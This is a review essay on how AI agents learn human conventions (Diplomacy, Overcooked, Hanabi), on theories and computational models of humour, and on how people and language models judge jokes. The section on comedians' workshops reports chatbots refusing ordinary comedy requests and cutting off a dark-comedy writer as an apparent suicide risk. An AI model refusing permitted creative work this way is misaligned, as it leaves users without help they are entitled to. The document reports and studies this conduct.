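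An earlier agent called DORA had learned without any human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but played poorly in the full game with partners other than itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, addressed this by penalising play that people would find strange. In their method, a player maximises

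u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ),

where u is the expected score, τ is a policy trained to imitate people, and D measures how far π departs from it. The best policy gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) e^{u(a)/λ}, so λ sets how much extra score justifies an unusual move.

Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, and that B would raise the player's score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.1, the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 for B, so the player chooses B about 23 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.01, the weight of B is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,200 and the player almost always chooses it. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, plans as if the other players had a range of λ values, some of them high, but uses a low value for its own play. It therefore models the others as behaving roughly like people and searches for a strong response.

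DORA, two versions of Diplodocus and a fourth agent each played 50 games against six people who didn't know which player was the machine. An equal share of the score would be about 14 per cent. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent, DORA averaged 13, and the fourth agent, which had trained to exploit an imitation of human players, averaged 23. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the tournament shows that Diplodocus is better than DORA, but not that it is better than the fourth agent or the best people.

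Giving an agent human data only at the start was not enough. One agent first learned to imitate people, then trained by self-play with no penalty for departing from human play, and its moves became less and less like people's. In games among artificial agents, its average score was 15 per cent, compared with 28 and 29 per cent for the two versions of Diplodocus.

### Language drift

Bakhtin and colleagues call language the clearest example of a convention that self-play could not find. Agents that start with no human data and can send each other arbitrary signals would almost certainly not develop English.

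Agents that start with English can also lose it, which is known as language drift. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate in the original version of Deal or No Deal. Liao and colleagues cite that study as evidence that self-play can gradually move a model away from language people can understand, even when the model first learned from human conversations. The reward depends on the deal, so a clumsy or garbled sentence doesn't lower the reward as long as the partner responds correctly. The partner is a copy that changes in the same way, so it keeps responding correctly.

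The usual solution was to keep the model close to one trained on human text. The Diplomacy work did this with a penalty, which is λ ln(1/τ) for an agent that always sends the same message, where τ is the probability of that message under the human-trained model. The penalty is 6.9λ for a natural sentence with a probability of one in a thousand, and 13.8λ for a garbled one with a probability of one in a million. With λ at 0.1, the agent would switch to the garbled sentence only if it gained more than 0.69 points by doing so.

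Liao and colleagues' experiment is evidence that drift is not inevitable. They used no such penalty, yet the gains GPT-3.5 made in self-play largely carried over to games with people. Its vocabulary even grew under the cooperative objective. However, the model began with far more knowledge of English than the 2017 agents, and it trained for at most ten rounds.

Some results still suggested that copies of a model shared conventions that people did not. After cooperative training, GPT-3.5 reached a deal in 91 per cent of games with a copy and 64 per cent of games with people, although human mistakes explain part of the difference. In another test, the model first learned from games that GPT-4 had played and then went through self-play. After the second round, it scored 5.8 both with a copy and with people. After the third, its score with people fell to 3.6, but a developer who looked only at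 its score with a copy, which was 5.6, would have missed the drop. The drop was much smaller from two other starting points, so it may be partly chance.

### Many partners or many kitchens

Human data is expensive, and for many tasks there is none. Many researchers have therefore recently tried to make agents flexible enough to work with anyone. They usually test these agents on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and a score. A cook who always walks clockwise around the counter works well with a partner who does the same, but blocks one who doesn't.

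For years, the standard remedy was to train an agent with a whole population of partners, including partly trained ones that stood in for less skilled players. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead. Their agent trained only with itself, but a program kept generating new layouts from about 10¹⁷ possibilities. A habit such as "the red cook goes up" doesn't help when the stove may be anywhere, so the agent has to learn something that applies more widely.

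Jha and colleagues tested their agent in two kitchens it had never seen, with 40 people in each. It scored higher than an agent that had trained in those kitchens with a population of partners, but lower than E3T, which had also trained there. E3T adds random moves to the partner during training and learns to predict what the partner will do. People nevertheless rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. In 100 new kitchens, tested without people, E3T and the population-trained agent both scored zero.

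But varied surroundings don't remove every private convention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by the paper's own method, which varies both. That method trains several agents separately across many environments, so that they form different habits, then trains a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

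In Overcooked, 73 people scored more with this agent than with five alternatives and rated it as more adaptable. The agent also learned to estimate its partner's skill. With a competent partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish the other soup, but with a beginner it made sure at least one soup got cooked. The comparison with people did not include E3T, so it is unclear which of the two is better.

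Training with partners that play badly can also be useful. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports good results from exposing agents to a variety of such partners, but in its tests with 40 people, agents generally scored lower with people than with other artificial agents. It attributes the gap to differences in how well people knew the game. Unfamiliar conventions could also lower scores.

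As of 2026, agents can work with strangers much better than the self-play agents of 2020 could, and some do so in Overcooked kitchens they have never seen. The tests with people are still short sessions of this simple game, in which both players want the same thing. Neither player has to give up reward for the other, so success is evidence about conventions rather than the social norms Bicchieri describes.

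### When the task settles the matter

Agents can learn some habits that suit people without any information about them. Jha and colleagues found that their agent collided with people less often than the other agents did, even though it had never trained with a person. They suggest that it had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way. Lewis's definition of a convention requires an alternative that would work equally well, so it covers which side to step to but hardly covers keeping out of the way, because always blocking one's partner would not work as well.

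Hanabi provides a more demanding test. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained artificial stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games from a website. They released 1,858 of those games for others to learn from, and compared several methods by how well each method played with the stand-ins and by its error in predicting the moves people had made.

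| Method | Uses human games | Average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitation of people | Yes | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Other-play | No | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation alone | Yes | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The best method, off-belief learning, used no data from human games. An agent first learns to take hints at face value, then builds more elaborate reasoning on that in stages. Every player already knows a hint's literal meaning because it is part of the rules, so an agent that starts there is unlikely to invent a code that nobody else can read.

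The last column shows that cooperating with people is different from behaving like them. Imitation alone predicted human moves best but scored worst, because an imitator tends to make mistakes in unfamiliar positions, and three mistakes reduce the score to zero. Agents trained with off-belief learning predicted people's moves less well but responded to them sensibly.

Knowledge of the community still helped. When Dizdarević and colleagues used the full collection of games to train the best response, its score rose from 19.41 to 22.59, close to the stand-ins' own score of 22.76. This is the most favourable case for human data, since the stand-ins had learned from the same games.

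A language model can also get information about a community from its prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training for Hanabi, averaged 5.43 points with the stand-ins. When Dizdarević and colleagues added a description of the website's conventions to the prompt, it averaged 9.91, less than half the score of off-belief learning. In three-player games the description made almost no difference, with averages of 14.38 points without it and 14.62 with it. These averages come from only 100 games each.

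The stand-ins are an imperfect substitute for people. They imitate players from one website, who all follow the same published family of conventions, so the methods might rank differently with players who have other habits. Dizdarević and colleagues also had not yet tested the stand-ins in games with live players.

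## What makes something funny, and why is it hard to state as a goal?

A comedian needs to know an audience's conventions because many jokes work by breaking one, while a Hanabi player needs to know its partner's conventions in order to follow them. Hanabi also has a score, but nobody has found a rule for calculating how funny a remark is. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several accounts of what such a rule would need to measure.

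### One pun, five explanations

*The Funny Thing About Incongruity* (Kao, Levy and Goodman, 2013) discusses the pun "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out." Each of the main theories of humour explains the pun differently.

On the incongruity-resolution account, a joke breaks an expectation and then makes sense in an unexpected way. In a pun about an angry magician who pulls his hare out, readers expect "hair", then realise that a magician might well pull out a hare. The ratings in *Humor experience facilitates ongoing cognitive tasks* suggest that the resolution matters as well as the surprise. Participants gave ordinary sentences an average funniness rating of 2.53, incongruous sentences that weren't puns 3.08, and puns 3.63. Incongruity alone therefore accounted for half the difference between ordinary sentences and puns. But an incongruity can be resolved without being funny.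 A cryptic crossword clue misleads the solver and then turns out to be logical, usually without getting a laugh.

The linguist Victor Raskin made the idea more precise in 1979. In his theory, a script is what people know about a familiar kind of situation. As Xie, Li and Pu (2020) summarise the theory in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, a joke must fit two different, opposed scripts. The magician's sentence fits both a conjuring trick and a tantrum, and a skilled performance is the opposite of a loss of control. But a thriller in which the kindly neighbour turns out to be the murderer can meet both conditions without being funny. Some amusing material, such as a single funny word, also has no story to reinterpret. Westbury and Hollis, in *Wriggly, Squiffy, Lummox, and Boobs*, built a model that predicts how funny people find single words.

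The superiority theory goes back to Plato and Aristotle, who thought that people laugh at the misfortunes and shortcomings of others. Here, they would be laughing at a magician who can't control his temper. According to the relief theory, laughter releases nervous pressure, which would explain why so many jokes are about sex and other taboos. The pressure here would have to come from the magician's anger. Neither theory explains why the joke depends on its wording. If "hare" becomes "rabbit", the magician is just as angry and undignified, but the joke no longer works.

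According to the benign-violation account, which the psychologists McGraw and Warren proposed in *Benign Violations* (2010), something is funny when it breaks a norm and seems harmless at the same time. Medical Xpress' *People think immoral behavior is funny* (2010) reports McGraw's explanation that puns break one rule of language while obeying another, so the sentence still makes sense. The magician's hare breaks the idiom about hair but fits the rest of the sentence.

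The Association for Psychological Science's *People Think Immoral Behavior Is Funny* includes McGraw and Warren's single counterexample to three of the older theories of humour. Accidentally killing one's spouse could involve incongruity, a release of tension and even a feeling of superiority, but it wouldn't be funny.

### The experiments behind benign violation

McGraw and Warren gave people pairs of short stories that differed in whether somebody broke a norm. In one pair, based on a tale about the guitarist Keith Richards, a dying father tells his son to do whatever he wants with his ashes. The son snorts them in one version and buries them in the other, and significantly more readers were amused when he snorted them. Improbable Research's *McGraw & Warren, humor zeroing* (2010) quotes another pair, in which a man either has sex with a chicken before cooking it or only marinates it. Readers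 answered yes or no to whether they were amused and whether they were disgusted, and the first version disgusted most of them.

Across five experiments, McGraw and Warren found that harmless moral violations tended to amuse people as well as disgust them. Seeing an act as both wrong and not wrong statistically accounted for the effect on laughter. That alone is weak evidence, because readers who are already laughing may be more willing to call the act acceptable. But McGraw and Warren also changed how harmless the acts seemed, and readers made to feel physically distant found the same immoral acts funnier.

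Distance is one of three things that can make a violation seem harmless. Peter McGraw gives an example of each in his own summary:

- distance, when the violation happened to someone else, happened long ago or doesn't seem real;
- weak commitment to the norm, as when people who aren't religious laugh at a church that gives away a Hummer, a large and expensive car;
- an alternative interpretation, as in play-fighting and tickling, where a mock attack is also a game.

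More distance doesn't always make something funnier. According to *Smiling at moral misbehaviors* (Franchin et al., 2023), a joke needs the right balance between distance and the severity of the outcome. A stubbed toe is funnier when it happened recently, because after a few years it no longer matters enough to count as a violation.

Warren and McGraw (2016), in *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, compared their benign violation theory with incongruity theories. Researchers have used "incongruity" in at least four ways, to mean surprise, juxtaposition, atypicality or a violation, and Warren and McGraw argued that none of these definitions separates funny experiences from unfunny ones well enough. They found that benign violation did better because it was less likely to classify joyous, amazing or tragic events as funny. They and a co-author later reviewed hundreds of studies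 and again favoured benign violation, as they explain in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Warren and McGraw had proposed the theory themselves, so an independent review would be stronger evidence.

They also claim, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reports, that their conditions are typically sufficient for humour as well as necessary. Exceptions are easy to find. Driving at 31 miles an hour in a 30 zone breaks a rule, and most drivers consider it harmless, but nobody finds it funny. The word "violation" can also be read very broadly. In *The Theory of Funniness*, Paul Kienitz objects that if it covers every broken expectation, it becomes another word for incongruity. This is a fair criticism of how the theory treats puns, but it has less force against the experiments, in which the violations were plain breaches of moral norms.

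### What a joker needs to know

If the benign violation theory is even roughly right, a joker has to know a norm, know that the audience holds it, and judge how serious a breach the audience will find harmless.

The church's Hummer shows how a mistake about any of these can ruin a joke. Listeners who think churches should live modestly but don't feel strongly about it may laugh. Those who see nothing odd in a church giving away an expensive car will wonder where the joke is, and devout members who care a great deal about modesty may be offended by the same words.

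Obeying norms is easier than joking about them. The agents in the poison experiment could simply avoid any berry that got them punished. An agent that joked about the taboo would have to come close to breaking it and predict when the others wouldn't punish it. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer inferred rules from what members of a group avoided doing, but it couldn't learn from this which violations they would have enjoyed. To joke on purpose, an agent must also represent what others think it ought to do, which is the harder half of Bicchieri's definition of a norm.

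In the article, which the Association for Psychological Science supplied to Medical Xpress, McGraw uses the same reasoning to explain why comedies do worse abroad than dramas and action films. He says the ways a violation can be harmless vary between cultures. Comedy that succeeds abroad tends to be physical, he adds, because anyone can recognise the violation.

### Scoring a pun

Puns are the easiest jokes to model mathematically, because a pun usually has two meanings and one word that connects them. Kao and colleagues treat "hare" and "hair" as two possible topics of the sentence about the magician. In their model, each of the other main words either relates to the topic or is noise. They asked 200 people how closely pairs of words such as "magician" and "hare" were related, and used the answers to calculate how probable each topic was.

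They define ambiguity as the entropy of the two probabilities, p and 1 − p:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If both meanings are equally likely, H is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the maximum for two meanings. With a 95/5 split, H is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. For the magician pun, H is 0.82 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 74/26.

"I went to the bank" is ambiguous without being funny, so Kao and colleagues added a measure of how far different words support different meanings. They call it distinctiveness. Let a be the probability that a word relates to the topic if the topic is "hare", and b the probability if the topic is "hair". The word then adds

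(a − b) × ln [a(1 − b) / b(1 − a)]

to the sentence's distinctiveness. If "magician" has a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, it adds 0.4 × ln 9, or about 0.88. If "pulled" has a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, it adds about 0.42. A word that goes equally well with both topics adds nothing.

Kao and colleagues tested the two measures on 235 sentences: 65 puns, 40 puns with one word changed to spoil the joke, and 130 ordinary sentences containing the same words. A hundred people rated how funny the sentences were. The table shows six of the sentences, with ambiguity converted to bits and funniness on a scale where 0 is about average.

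| Sentence | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.82 | 3.41 | 1.71 |
| The professor got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.83 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| Most people have lots of hair on their heads. | 0.00 | 3.92 | −0.34 |
| The hare ran rapidly through the fields. | 0.08 | 2.79 | −0.40 |
| It was an emotional wedding. Even the cake was in tiers. | 0.48 | 3.42 | 1.54 |
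| It was an emotional wedding. Even the mother-in-law was in tiers. | 1.00 | 2.92 | 0.06 |

Changing the magician to a professor barely changes the ambiguity, but it removes the main word supporting "hare", and the joke largely disappears. The mother-in-law sentence is as ambiguous as a sentence with two meanings can be, yet hardly anyone found it funny. The sentence about hair on people's heads has the highest distinctiveness in the table because its words fit one meaning much better than the other, which also leaves no second meaning to discover.

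Across all the sentences, funniness correlated with ambiguity at 0.33 and with distinctiveness at 0.21. Together, the two measures explained 14.5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Part of that comes from telling puns from ordinary sentences, which is a different task from telling good puns from bad ones. *What's in a pun?* distinguishes joke competence, the ability to recognise that a text is a joke, from humour competence, the ability to appreciate how funny it is.

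Ambiguity seems to help identify puns but not predict how funny they are. Kao, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *A Computational Model of Linguistic Humor in Puns*, extended the test to 435 sentences. According to Linglib, an online library of linguistic models, the correlation between ambiguity and funniness among the puns alone was 0.03, which is no better than chance. Distinctiveness did help predict which puns people found funnier.

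### Measuring surprise with a language model

Most jokes don't depend on two words that sound alike. Xie and colleagues developed two measures for any joke with a set-up and a punchline, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. As GPT-2 reads the punchline, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Surprisal measures how unlikely it found the tokens that did come next:

S = −(1/n) Σ log vᵢ(yᵢ),

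where n is the length of the punchline and vᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability GPT-2 gave to the token at position i. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 6 bits, and the average is 3.

Uncertainty is the average entropy of the model's predictions at the same positions:

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_w vᵢ(w) log vᵢ(w),

where w runs over the whole vocabulary. It is high when many continuations seemed possible, whichever one followed. Xie and colleagues expected jokes to score highly because, on Raskin's theory, the set-up must allow more than one interpretation.

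Both measures tended to be higher for jokes. On a collection of 1,526 jokes and 1,526 other texts, a classifier that used both measures identified 58.3 per cent of the texts correctly, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. But a classifier that used only the meanings of the words, and not how the punchline related to the set-up, identified 82.3 per cent correctly. Adding the two measures raised this to 83.7 per cent. The jokes were therefore much easier to identify by their vocabulary and subject matter than by their structure. The test also did not measure which jokes were funnier.

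*Pun Generation with Surprise* (He, Peng and Liang, 2019) measures how surprising a pun word is in its local context and divides that by how surprising it is in the whole sentence. In one example, someone who has swallowed food colouring feels they have "dyed a little inside". Given only the neighbouring words, "dyed" is much less likely than "died", but the earlier mention of food colouring makes it more plausible. If "died" were 64 times as likely as "dyed" given the neighbouring words, but only 4 times as likely given the whole sentence, the local surprise would be 6 bits, the global surprise 2 bits, and the ratio 3.

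In two sets of puns and ordinary sentences, the ratio correlated with funniness at 0.46 and 0.58. Among the puns alone, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.08, and either could have been due to chance. Ambiguity had no correlation with funniness among the puns, while distinctiveness had correlations of 0.41 and 0.27. He and colleagues concluded that no single measure was reliable enough to generate puns by maximising it.

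Their theory was more useful for generating puns. They wrote a program that finds a sentence containing "hair cut", changes "hair" to "hare", and puts a word related to "hare" near the beginning, which produces "the greyhound stopped to get a hare cut". Human judges counted 31 per cent of the program's attempts as successful puns, compared with 9 per cent for an earlier neural network.

### Why these measures make poor rewards

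A condition can be necessary for humour without being sufficient. Nearly every pun is ambiguous, but so are many dull sentences. This matters little when a researcher is describing jokes that people have already written, but it matters in reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever text scores highest, even if no comedian would write it.

Surprise is the clearest example of a feature of humour that would make a poor reward by itself. A token to which GPT-2 assigns a one-in-a-million probability has a surprisal of about 20 bits, so random tokens would easily outscore a good punchline. Shuffling a joke's words would usually raise its score too. Yet people seem to prefer jokes that they can understand quickly. *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* tested 50 puns and found that participants spent less time on the funnier ones, although the puns that the researchers considered more incongruous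 also tended to be funnier. A good reward would therefore have to favour a large incongruity that is easy to resolve.

Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Wings of Imagination*, tried to build in that balance when they used language models to write captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. One cartoon shows an office meeting with gigantic coffee cups. The system identifies the opposed scripts, follows a chain of associations from coffee to milk to a cow, and arrives at the caption "HR says we can expense a cow now." To choose further associations, it gives each candidate word a score that includes the term

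s + s e⁻ˢ × o,

where s is the word's similarity in meaning to the idea it would join and o is how far the two contrast, both between 0 and 1. An unrelated word with s = 0.1 and o = 1 scores only 0.19, while a related but contrasting one with s = 0.6 and o = 0.8 scores 0.86. The term therefore screens out nonsense. It doesn't identify what is funny, since a plain synonym, with s = 1 and o = 0, scores 1. The whole system beat competing methods by about 7 per cent on average, which again suggests that humour theory works better as a recipe than as a score.

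Another problem is that jokes lose their surprise when repeated. Suppose a listener hearing a joke for the first time gives the word "hare" one chance in a thousand, which makes it carry about 10 bits of surprise. Once the listener knows the joke, the word carries almost none. A scoring formula, or a model judge that starts each time with an empty context, would give the hundredth telling the same score as the first. Training on such a score could teach a model to tell the same good joke every time. Penalising all repetition would also be wrong, because catchphrases and running jokes depend on it.

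A score based only on a joke's text also leaves out its delivery. In four experiments with 999 participants, described in PsyPost's *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process*, Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz found that people enjoy comedy more when they can take it in easily. A mumbled punchline may therefore fail with an audience that would have laughed at the same words spoken clearly. The speaker's identity matters too. A comedian can joke about a group they belong to in terms that would be insulting from an outsider, but a reward based only on the words would be the same in both cases.

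Scoring the ingredients of a benign violation separately and averaging them, as SOTOPIA does with its seven criteria, would not be enough either. Suppose a judge rates each remark from 0 to 10 for how far it breaks a norm and for how harmless it seems. A polite remark about the weather gets 0 and 10, a cruel insult gets 10 and 0, and a mild joke gets 5 and 5. All three average 5. Multiplying the ratings instead gives 0, 0 and 25, which ranks the joke first. But the judge still has to decide whose norms to use, and an audience in another town might rate the joke 2 and 9, or 9 and 1.

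### Comedians and cautious models

Training a language model to suit everybody involves a choice about whose norms count. Google DeepMind researchers saw the consequences in 2023, when they invited 20 professional comedians to write with such models. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) describes the workshops, which half the comedians attended at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and half online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

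The models averaged 54.6 out of 100 on an index of how well a tool supports creative work. A score of 50 counts as mediocre and 90 as excellent. The comedians found the models useful for quick first drafts and for the structure of a scene, but usually had to supply the humour themselves. Six comedians called the output bland or generic, and one said it was like "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s", but slightly less racist.

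The models also refused some requests. One comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about maintaining a respectful and inclusive environment. Another participant noticed that a model wouldn't write a monologue about an Asian woman but wrote one from the perspective of a white man. A comedian who writes dark material said the model had stopped helping him, apparently because it had flagged him as a suicide risk. Such filters exist to prevent harm, including harm to the groups these comedians belonged to, but they treated the comedians' perspectives on their own lives as harmful.

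Mirowski and colleagues attribute much of this to the way developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, using ratings that are supposed to represent people everywhere. The ratings leave out who is speaking and to whom, although both affect whether an audience takes offence. On the benign-violation account, blandness and refusals both arise because the model avoids whatever any large group might consider a violation, which leaves it little to joke about. One comedian said of comedy in general that "the broader appeal something has, the less great it could be".

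The study is better evidence of a conflict between norms than of what language models can do. Mirowski and colleagues deliberately recruited comedians who already used AI, and expected them to complain about blandness, bias, censorship and missing context. They used models from 2023 and acknowledge that more elaborate prompting might have produced better material. They suggest training models on feedback from particular communities, so that each community's norms apply, but accept that relying on a small group to prevent harm has its own risks. Some comedians doubted that this would be enough, because a model has no life experience to draw on and no information about the audience or setting. Mirowski and colleagues also note that even a model that used a community's reclaimed insults correctly might not be welcome to use them, since it can't belong to the community.

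More recent work suggests that better prompts can make models less bland. The computer scientist Tony Veale describes the default humour of most language models as "weak tea" in an account of his joke-writing system, Side-Splitter. The system gives GPT-4.1 examples of two comic strategies, one of which is to set up a compliment and then undermine it, and filters the results by how differently two audiences would react. The model rates from 0 to 100 how offensive a joke would be to a supporter of its target, and then, in a fresh context, how offensive it would be to a critic. The system keeps jokes for which the difference between the ratings is at least 25, so it would keep a joke rated 70 and 15.

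Veale measures offence because he considers language models good at detecting it, whereas they tend to overrate the weakest jokes and underrate the strongest. His filter therefore selects for offence rather than funniness, and a plain insult could pass it. The filter does take into account whose norms a joke breaks, which the comedians had found missing. However, fewer than 5 per cent of the 5,000 jokes the system had accepted were more offensive to critics than to supporters. When Veale asked for a routine about guns, nearly every joke was against them. His solution is to change the subject, so that a comedian who wants to favour Elon Musk, for example, can ask for jokes about NASA or General Motors.

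## How is funniness measured, and do the judges agree?

No formula reliably separates good jokes from poor ones, so researchers rely on judges such as paid raters, a magazine's readers or a language model. These judges can rate the same jokes very differently.

### Ratings and agreement

The simplest method is to show raters one joke at a time and ask for a score. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020), a contest in which programs predicted how funny people found edited news headlines, used graded scores because the labels "funny" and "not funny" don't show how funny a headline is. But graded scores are hard to compare between raters. A generous rater may give 4 out of 5 to a joke they found barely funny, while a stern one gives 3 to the funniest joke they saw that day. If the two rated different jokes, the average scores will be misleading.

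Raters will also sometimes agree by luck. The usual correction, called kappa, is

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so 0 means no better than luck and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two raters each call half the jokes funny and agree on 60 per cent of them. If they had answered at random, they would have agreed on 50 per cent, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Higher raw agreement can mean less. If each rater calls only one joke in ten funny, luck alone produces agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent, and actual agreement of 85 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.17.

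In most labelling tasks, a low kappa means the instructions were unclear or the raters were careless. With jokes, it may only mean the raters have different tastes, and kappa doesn't show which is the cause.

### Paired comparisons and tournaments

Asking raters which of two jokes is funnier avoids the problem that some raters score more generously than others. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since 50 jokes make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs.

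To turn the results into a ranking, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference d between two ratings. On the Elo scale familiar from chess, the chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used this method to rank nine language models by the jokes they wrote. The main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was one of the nine. On news headlines, Kimi K2 came second with 1,157 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro third with 1,115. That 42-point lead gives Kimi K2 an expected win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.105)), or only about 56 per cent. GPT-5 came first, 151 points ahead of Kimi K2, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 70 per cent.

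A rating has meaning only relative to the other contestants. In *HumorGen* (2026), by the same two researchers, GPT-5 scored 1,379 among 15 models on 50 headlines, compared with 1,308 among nine models on 300 headlines. The same model judged both tournaments, but the numbers of contestants and headlines differed, so the higher rating doesn't mean GPT-5 became funnier.

In a Swiss tournament, contestants play others with similar records so far, which means not every pair has to meet on every prompt. Ajayi and Mitra needed 12 comparisons per prompt with this system instead of 36. The first and the last two places stayed the same.

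When people pick the funnier of two jokes, the winner may only be the less bad one. Humor Arena, a website described in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026), also lets voters answer that both jokes are good or both are bad. But Tikhonov and Ivanov discarded those answers when they trained a model to predict people's preferences.

### Millions of votes on cartoon captions

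Every week, *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released the votes from 365 of these contests, with over 2.2 million captions and 250 million ratings by late 2024. The magazine's staff first remove captions that are offensive or make no attempt at a joke. Members of the public then rate the rest as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average rating is 1.21. Even the ten best captions in each contest average 1.82, which is below "somewhat funny".

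A contest receives about 6,000 captions, and dividing the ratings equally would waste most of them on weak ones. An algorithm called a multi-armed bandit therefore chooses which caption to show next. In its simplest version, it shows the caption with the highest value of

m + √(2 ln(4n²) / n),

where m is the caption's average so far and n is its number of ratings. The second term is a bonus for captions with few ratings. A caption that averages 1.6 after 100 ratings has a value of 1.6 + 0.46 = 2.06, and one that averages 1.2 after 20 ratings has 1.2 + 0.86 = 2.06, so the two are level. If the second caption keeps averaging 1.2, its bonus shrinks and the algorithm shows it less often.

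As a result, the top 5 per cent of captions receive an average of 821 ratings and the bottom half about 85. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the average is about 0.02 with 821 ratings and 0.07 with 85. The ranking is therefore more precise near the top than lower down.

Zhang and colleagues first used the votes to test how well possible judges could tell captions in the top ten from captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009. Shown one caption from each group, paid crowd workers picked the higher-ranked one about 61 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 67 per cent. Shown all ten captions from each group, GPT-4 Turbo improved to 77.5 per cent, while the crowd workers scored just below 60. A former cartoon editor of the magazine reached 94 per cent.

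Language models then wrote ten captions for each of 91 cartoons. GPT-4 Turbo rated Claude 3 Opus's captions funnier than the ten best human captions for 54 per cent of the cartoons. Crowd workers preferred Claude's captions only 35 per cent of the time, and the former editor preferred them 1.6 per cent of the time. He found the human captions more concise and better phrased.

Anyone who relied on GPT-4 Turbo as a judge would have concluded that Claude was already beating the best contestants. The earlier test did not reveal this problem because it used only human-written captions, and a judge may rank those well but still overrate a language model's wordier style.

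### Predicting which caption the crowd prefers

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published at the language-processing conference EMNLP, tested whether newer models had improved at this task. It used the same comparison between a top-ten caption and one ranked near 1,000, and a harder one between a caption ranked 30 to 39 and one ranked 300 to 309. A random guess would be right half the time in both.

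| Judge | Top 10 against about 1,000 | About 30 against about 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| o3 | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| o1 | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o with prompting | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o after training on votes | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

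Several years of new models had not clearly improved on the 67 per cent accuracy achieved on the earlier benchmark. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests, a tiny part of the available votes, and tested it on 100 other contests. Its accuracy rose to 84.7 per cent. Without explanations of the jokes, the trained model scored 79.4 per cent. Correcting faulty descriptions of the cartoons also helped. Telling a model to judge like a *New Yorker* reader, a lawyer or a literature student made little difference.

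The trained model's apparent equality with the experts is weak evidence that it judges humour as well as they do. The experts judged only 50 contests and different pairs of captions, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The experts were also asked to choose the funnier caption, whereas the model was trained to predict the crowd's choice. An expert whose taste differs from the crowd's therefore scores lower on this test without being a worse judge of humour.

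The experts also disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.36 on the easier pairs and 0.23 on the harder ones. Zhou and colleagues also report raw agreement of 77 and 68 per cent. If chance agreement were 50 per cent, this would give kappas of 0.55 and 0.35, so the reported kappas must correct for chance differently. Both measures show less agreement on the harder pairs, where the captions are closer in rank.

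The comparison found no progress, but its newest models date from the first half of 2025, so the finding may not hold for 2026 models.

### Explaining, ranking and writing

A judge might choose the wrong caption because it missed the joke, or because it understood the joke but had different taste. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding separately with HumorBench, a set of about 300 captioned cartoons, each with one to three facts that a correct explanation must include. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels and that the word is also meant literally here.

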